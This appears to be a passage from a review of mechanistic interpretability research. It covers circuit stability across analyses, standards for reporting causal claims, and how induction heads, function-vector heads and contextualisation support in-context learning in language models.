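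Circuits from different samples of the same band had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. The circuits still worked almost as well outside their own bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 88% to 96% on the band used for the search and 86% to 95% on the others. In the largest model, at most 27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three searches, but the circuits performed just as well on one another's test prompts.

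Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. In the largest, they included all 25 heads whose attention followed the induction pattern. The researchers conclude that the circuits perform the same computation. They also trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. The same analysis correctly found different circuits for the two rules, so it can detect a real difference, at least in a simple case.

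One piece of their evidence is less convincing. They report that connections specific to one band improve accuracy almost as much on other bands. But this improvement equals the whole accuracy gap between the core common to all five conditions and the complete circuits, and elsewhere they attribute nearly all of that gap to connections shared by at least three conditions. The supposedly band-specific connections they tested therefore seem to include many shared ones, which would help on every band anyway.

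Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches the opposite conclusion using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven analytic choices together, including the search method, replacement value, performance measure and sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour was in a large circuit in early layers, and the next (28%) was that it was in a small circuit in late layers.

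In reply to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Agreement was 60%, but two unrelated circuits can also agree often if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale found 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

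The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If two circuits are each right with probability p and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 79% for circuits with 88% accuracy and 92% for circuits with 96% accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement of 78% to 93%, roughly what unrelated errors would produce at its circuits' accuracies. In both studies, two circuits could therefore perform equally well on average but fail on different prompts.

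Unrelated errors don't prove that the computations differ, because removing different connections could add different noise to the same computation. Many of Mahale's circuits also barely perform the task. A third of them contain only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and average accuracy ranges from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits whose answers are mostly random will agree only by chance. In addition, Mahale does not state whether circuits found with different prompt samples were compared on the same prompts. If they weren't, kappa would be close to zero even for identical circuits.

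The evidence therefore supports a stable core in the copying task better than it supports any exact list of connections. The equivalent check for context-matching heads would be to repeat the probe on resampled sequences and with thresholds other than 85%. Heads that appear every time would be better candidates for an explanation than heads that appear only with a particular set of sequences or threshold.

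### What researchers should report

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Mahale proposes a stricter standard for evidence that companies might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The analyst would list all defensible analyses and report what share of them support the most common claim. In Mahale's study only 41% did, while the loosest of the three proposed standards required 80%. The 41% figure depends on which analyses count as defensible, and including circuits that cannot do the task makes agreement harder to reach.

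A result can be stable across analyses and still be wrong if they all share a mistaken assumption. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state the conditions under which their evidence supports one causal explanation over others. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused, and that the performance measure captures the behaviour in question. They also recommend testing at least one assumption and explaining how the conclusions would change if it failed.

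The explanation relies on the assumption that head 14-3 gets information about previous tokens only from head 13-4. Stating this assumption would show readers which other heads to ablate to test it.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that six discussed some such assumptions, four stated none, and none had a section devoted to them. They judged that five papers used a performance score to support a causal claim without stating why the score identified the cause, and that three more partly did so. One person classified the papers, which were not a random sample. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two people worked from abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts stated their assumptions. They agreed on the level of disclosure for only 57% of the papers. The audit gives examples of the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

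*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) relates each kind of claim to the evidence it needs. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which has three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. In research on latent contexts, probes belong to the first level and ablations to the second. The claim that a model predicted y on one prompt because a head represented context A is counterfactual, so it belongs to the third.

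Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next, and that ablating a circuit does not show that the mechanism is located only there. Unlike in most causal research, an experimenter studying a transformer can run the same prompt with and without a change. It is harder to know that the change altered the context and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which alternative explanations the available interventions cannot distinguish, so that a claim covers all of them rather than one favoured explanation.

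Common guidelines would also make studies easier to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for such guidelines and proposes developing them through continuous collaborative review. Mahale recounts its example of two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct but impossible to compare directly.

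### The cost of full standards and the value of partial explanations

Meeting all of these standards would take a lot of computation and researchers' time. Exact scores require about two runs of the model for every connection and prompt, or 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small on 100 prompts. The circuit searches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 hours of GPU time, which limited the study to three searches per condition. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Stating assumptions takes far less work, and Lin and Liu ask researchers to test only one of them.

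An incomplete explanation can still lead to useful predictions. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal, so the model would write one bracket where two were needed. They also predicted that unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment would make it write two where one was enough.

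The complete model made both errors. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the error on long lists, which Gao and colleagues had predicted from a sparse model. The circuit failed the strictest test of faithfulness, but studying it revealed mistakes that a high score on the original task would not have.

The token-matching account of adaptive induction heads makes a similar prediction. If the heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B can match only the last three tokens, the model's errors late in a chunk should be concentrated at the roughly 5% of positions where another chunk type contains the same three tokens in the same order. If the model represents the chunk's type, it should predict well at those positions too, because earlier tokens in the chunk still identify the type.

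## Do these circuits explain learning from examples in natural language?

A few-shot prompt gives a language model some solved examples and a new query, such as "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →". The unstated variable is now the task, naming a country's capital. Olsson and colleagues set out to show that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying, even in large models. But "Tokyo" isn't in this prompt, so an induction head can't copy it. Later studies have looked for heads that carry information about the task itself.

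### Function-vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that a few attention heads write a compact summary of the task, called a function vector or task vector, at the end of a few-shot prompt. Adding this vector to a run whose prompt has no useful examples makes the model perform the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the heads that write these vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

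To score a head, they first averaged its output over intact prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Madrid, and replaced the head's output in the shuffled run with the average:

score = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

This is a form of denoising. The shuffled examples no longer show which answer goes with which input, so a higher probability must come from the inserted output.

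The top 2% of heads by this score barely overlapped with the top 2% by induction score. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the others had 5% to 15%. However, the top heads on one measure typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so ablating many induction heads also removes heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of each ablation, removing the strongest induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

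They used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

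The comparison favours function-vector heads because they are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected for their attention on random tokens. The second version also leaves intact any induction head that strongly affects few-shot answers. The results show that a high induction score alone is a poor guide to a head's importance for these tasks, but attention to earlier successors may still play a part, since some of the heads left intact may use it.

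Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

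*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* provides evidence against a strict version of this idea. Its training method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment can't rule out that a small number are needed.

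### Few-shot accuracy and token loss

Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. By this measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

This measure can miss serious damage. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. An ablation that adds 0.5 nats at both positions leaves the difference at 0.4, as if in-context learning were unharmed.

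*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports the loss at each position, and the pattern is close to this example. The researchers trained three models with a final depth of 36 layers on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer. The second, called grown, started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of its layers during training. The third, called looped, applied one block of eight layers twice in every forward pass. The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, with the same exclusions.

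Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads in all three models, while removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more. With 9% of the heads removed, the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing along the text. Induction heads became more important for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, while function-vector heads remained more important throughout the text in the ordinary model.

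How a model acquires its depth may therefore affect which heads it relies on, even when the training text is the same. The grown and looped models also lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one when the researchers removed many induction heads. But they trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### From the examples to the final position

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information about the task reaches the end of the prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Each example in the prompt consists of an input, a tab and an output. The prompt ends with the query and a tab, and the model predicts the answer from this final tab.

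To cut the connection from position A to position B, they changed only what B reads from A. In every layer and head, B received the keys and values that A would have had in a prompt of random words with the same layout. Other positions still read A's normal keys and values. The simplest circuit they tested keeps three kinds of connection:

1. Each output reads from its own input.
2. The final tab reads from all the outputs.
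3. The final tab reads from the query.

This circuit processes the examples separately and collects the results at the end. Bakalova and colleagues then added connections between examples where the simplest circuit fell short. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, measured on 100 queries per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Task | Full model | Simplest circuit | Selected circuit |
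|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

For copying, the selected circuit is the simplest one. For capitalisation, each output also reads from all earlier outputs. In the other three tasks, each input and output reads from its counterpart in the preceding example. The same circuits recovered at least 90% of the full model's accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, which is good evidence that they are not specific to one model size.

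Most connections between examples operate in the lower half of the network, before the results are combined at the final tab token. Bakalova and colleagues therefore call the two stages contextualisation and aggregation. The heads with the highest function-vector scores mostly belong to the aggregation stage.

They then tested what the connections carry by replacing the keys and values with those from other prompts. The model was just as accurate when the final tab read from entirely different examples of the same task, so the final tab does not depend on the particular words. When the inputs and outputs were of the right kind but wrongly paired, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks but kept over 90% of its accuracy on the person-to-sport task. The connections between examples carry mainly the type of input or output, such as "country" or "city", and sometimes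 the task itself.

In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence of strategies in a small transformer trained on three synthetic tasks. Each task randomly assigned labels to the same 64 classes of items. The prompt held four labelled items from one task, and the query was always a new item. At first the model ignored the examples and was right 30% to 40% of the time. It then began to attend to the labels alone, which raised accuracy to about 75%. Finally, its first layer combined each item with its label and its second layer collected the pairs, and accuracy reached 100%. The last stage resembles Gemma's simplest circuit, while the middle stage, like the person-to-sport task, does not depend on correct pairing.

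### Does the final position match the query with similar examples?

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model handles few-shot prompts by retrieving the labels of examples that resemble the query. This mechanism is close to the matching in an induction head.

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether attention depends on a match between the query word and particular examples. They replaced either the queries or the keys in the connections from the outputs to the final tab with those from other prompts for the same task. If attention depended on such a match, either change should have disrupted it, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. For example, country-to-capital accuracy with ten examples was 80% before and 81% after either replacement.

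The values must therefore carry the task information, rather than the choice of example to attend to. This differs from Saanum and colleagues' circuit, where the context determines which successor receives attention. But because the replacement prompts came from the same task, attention could still depend on the task or on the tabs. Cho and colleagues also studied text classification, where a similar example is more likely to have the right label, so both accounts may be correct for different tasks.

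### Ambiguous examples

Contextualisation matters more when some examples fit two tasks. The past tense of "put" is "put", so "put → put" could come from either the past-tense task or the copying task. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts with seven such verbs and three unambiguous ones. The full model was still 95% accurate, but the simplest circuit's accuracy fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Adding connections between neighbouring examples raised accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of connections that also used the tabs within the examples raised it to about 90%.

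An ideal predictor would handle these prompts easily. "Put → put" is equally likely under both tasks, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them, while a single "go → went" rules out copying. The simplest circuit instead behaves as if it added up ten separate votes, seven of which look like copying.

Contextualisation might fix this in two ways. Information that the task is past tense could pass from the unambiguous examples to the ambiguous ones, or the unambiguous examples could come to carry more weight. Bakalova and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing what the final tab read from each group. Starting from the 90% circuit, they replaced the information from the ambiguous examples with information from a prompt with only ambiguous verbs. Accuracy stayed at 90%, so the final answer does not depend on the ambiguous examples receiving information about the task.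 Replacing the information from the unambiguous examples with information from a prompt with no ambiguous verbs lowered accuracy to 46%.

Each unambiguous example already indicates the past-tense task on its own, so it must gain some other information from the presence of ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues think this information allows the unambiguous examples to override the ambiguous ones. A general conflict between activations from different prompts is a less likely explanation, because the same kind of replacement did no harm to the ambiguous group. It is still unclear what the added information is and which heads supply it.

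### Finding the country on the way to its capital

Some tasks also require an intermediate step that the prompt never mentions. For the prompt "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,", the answer is Rome, and a natural way to find it is to identify Italy first. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B does this.

The main experiment is the kind of transfer test described in the previous section. Suppose the donor prompt asks for calling codes and ends with the Canadian city Oshawa, so its answer is 1. The experimenters insert a head's output from the end of this prompt into the prompt about capitals. If the output represents Canada, the model should answer "Ottawa", which is neither prompt's original answer.

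One pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. One test moved the pair's outputs from prompts about universities and calling codes into prompts about cities and capitals. The predicted answer then reached the model's top ten at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. Before the change, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The pair also produced similar outputs whenever the queries belonged to the same country, whatever the type of question.

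The model turned the donor's country into the kind of answer the recipient required, so the heads can't simply have passed on the donor's answer. This is much better evidence that the heads represent the country than a probe or an ablation provides. But the country is a fact about the query. The latent context, which determines the kind of answer that should follow, is the choice between capital and calling code.

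The researchers looked for this choice by patching between prompts that differed only in the type of output. Most of the heads they selected for illustration were in later layers. The heads' outputs were similar whenever the required type was the same, even after shuffling had removed the pairing between inputs and answers. These heads therefore seem to carry the type of output separately from the country.

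More examples made the country heads more influential. With two examples, their outputs already distinguished countries to some extent, but inserting those outputs had little effect on the answer. Here too, the information was present before the model made much use of it. Gemma-2-2B had a weaker, noisier version of the same circuit and was much less accurate.

### A latent context with a continuous value

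In the same paper, the researchers also trained two-layer transformers from scratch on tasks defined by a number. In one task, each example's output is its input plus the same unstated offset k, as in "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where k = 4 and the answer is 6. The researchers obtained a task vector by averaging the second attention layer's output over 200 prompts with the same offset.

The task vectors for different offsets lay almost exactly on a line, in order of size, and one direction accounted for more than 99.9% of their variation. The researchers then replaced the normal vector with a mixture of the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, t₁ and t₂:

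inserted vector = (1 − β) t₁ + β t₂

If position on the line encodes the offset, the same mixture of the two offsets should determine the answer. With offsets of 1 and 10 and β = 1/3, the model should add 4. The predicted answer was usually the models' top answer and almost always among their top three.

In a second task, the model had to continue a path around a circle of unknown radius. The task vectors were again ordered by radius, this time along a smooth curve, and mixing them moved the predicted points to intermediate radii. These interventions test a specific numerical prediction. D'Angelo and Flammarion's explanation of lag weights still lacks such a test. But the interventions were done on small trained models, so they do not show that language models represent continuous contexts in the same way.

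### Giving the model what the examples would have supplied

In the 2026 workshop paper *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel studied abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. One such rule might be that the third word repeats the first. Wessel describes a circuit in three model families, with stages called abstraction, induction and retrieval.

Wessel patched activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% when the receiving prompt had no examples, and from 17% to 88% when it had one. Patches at the induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common, so their effect can't depend on copying a particular answer.

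This is strong evidence of sufficiency, because a prompt without examples contains no information about the rule. The patched activations must supply that information, and the rest of the model must already be able to use it. The 1% baseline doesn't show that the model is unable to follow the rule, because the baseline prompt doesn't indicate which rule to follow.

Function vectors had a similar effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel's second workshop version, reports that scaling the vectors and adding them to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors largely replaced the induction stage but did not help if the retrieval stage was damaged. The vector is therefore an input to a computation that later components have to complete.

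Wessel concludes that the circuit is present in the weights before the model sees any examples and that examples amplify it. The patching results support this for the later stages but do not show how the model extracts the rule from the examples, since the donor run has already extracted it. They also do not show that the patched route is the only one. Patching other activations might remove some of the remaining 44% of errors made without examples.

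### A neuron for German

A model can also use a context it has detected to select among word sequences it learned in training. Lucia Quirke, Lovis Heindrich and colleagues studied a neuron in a small language model that responds to German text. They found that other neurons in late layers recognise and continue common German sequences only when the German neuron is active.

For example, "die" is a common article in German and a verb in English, so different words tend to follow it in the two languages. A circuit of this kind could boost the German continuations only in German text. This is close to the latent-context problem defined in the first section, except that the weights store both the contexts and their typical sequences. It therefore resembles choosing among Gibson and colleagues' fixed Markov chains more than discovering new chunk types in a prompt.

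The circuit also developed differently from the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models. The German detector and the neurons for particular sequences formed separately early in training, and each was useful on its own. They began to work together only later, and did so gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

### Parts of the synthetic account that remain untested

The best-tested counterpart in natural language is a summary of the task or an intermediate concept that later layers use. Function vectors restore correct answers when the examples are uninformative, and moving a country signal between prompts changes the answer as predicted. Bakalova and colleagues also tested how the model combines evidence from separate examples.

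The central claim about adaptive induction heads, that an inferred context directs their attention to the right successor, has much less evidence. Saanum and colleagues measured attention on English prompts, including the one about San Antonio, but ran their ablations on synthetic sequences. In addition, their proposed circuit places context-matching heads before the adaptive induction heads, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads slightly deeper than induction heads on average. Many function-vector heads may therefore act too late to guide an induction head's attention.

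The few-shot studies also keep the same task throughout each prompt. Even the ambiguous verbs fit the past-tense task. Collecting information from all the examples is therefore reasonable, as is averaging over all successors when one transition matrix applies throughout. None of these experiments requires the model to detect a change of task.

One could test both missing parts with a prompt that alternates between runs of capitals and runs of languages. "Japan → Tokyo" would appear in a run of capitals and "Japan → Japanese" in a run of languages, and the prompt would end with "Japan →" in a new run of languages. The last two tokens match both earlier cases, so an induction head would need information about the current run to attend more to "Japanese". One could then replace the outputs of candidate context heads with their outputs at the end of a matching prompt whose last run contains capitals.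 If those heads supply the context, the induction head's attention should move to "Tokyo", and the model's answer should change too.
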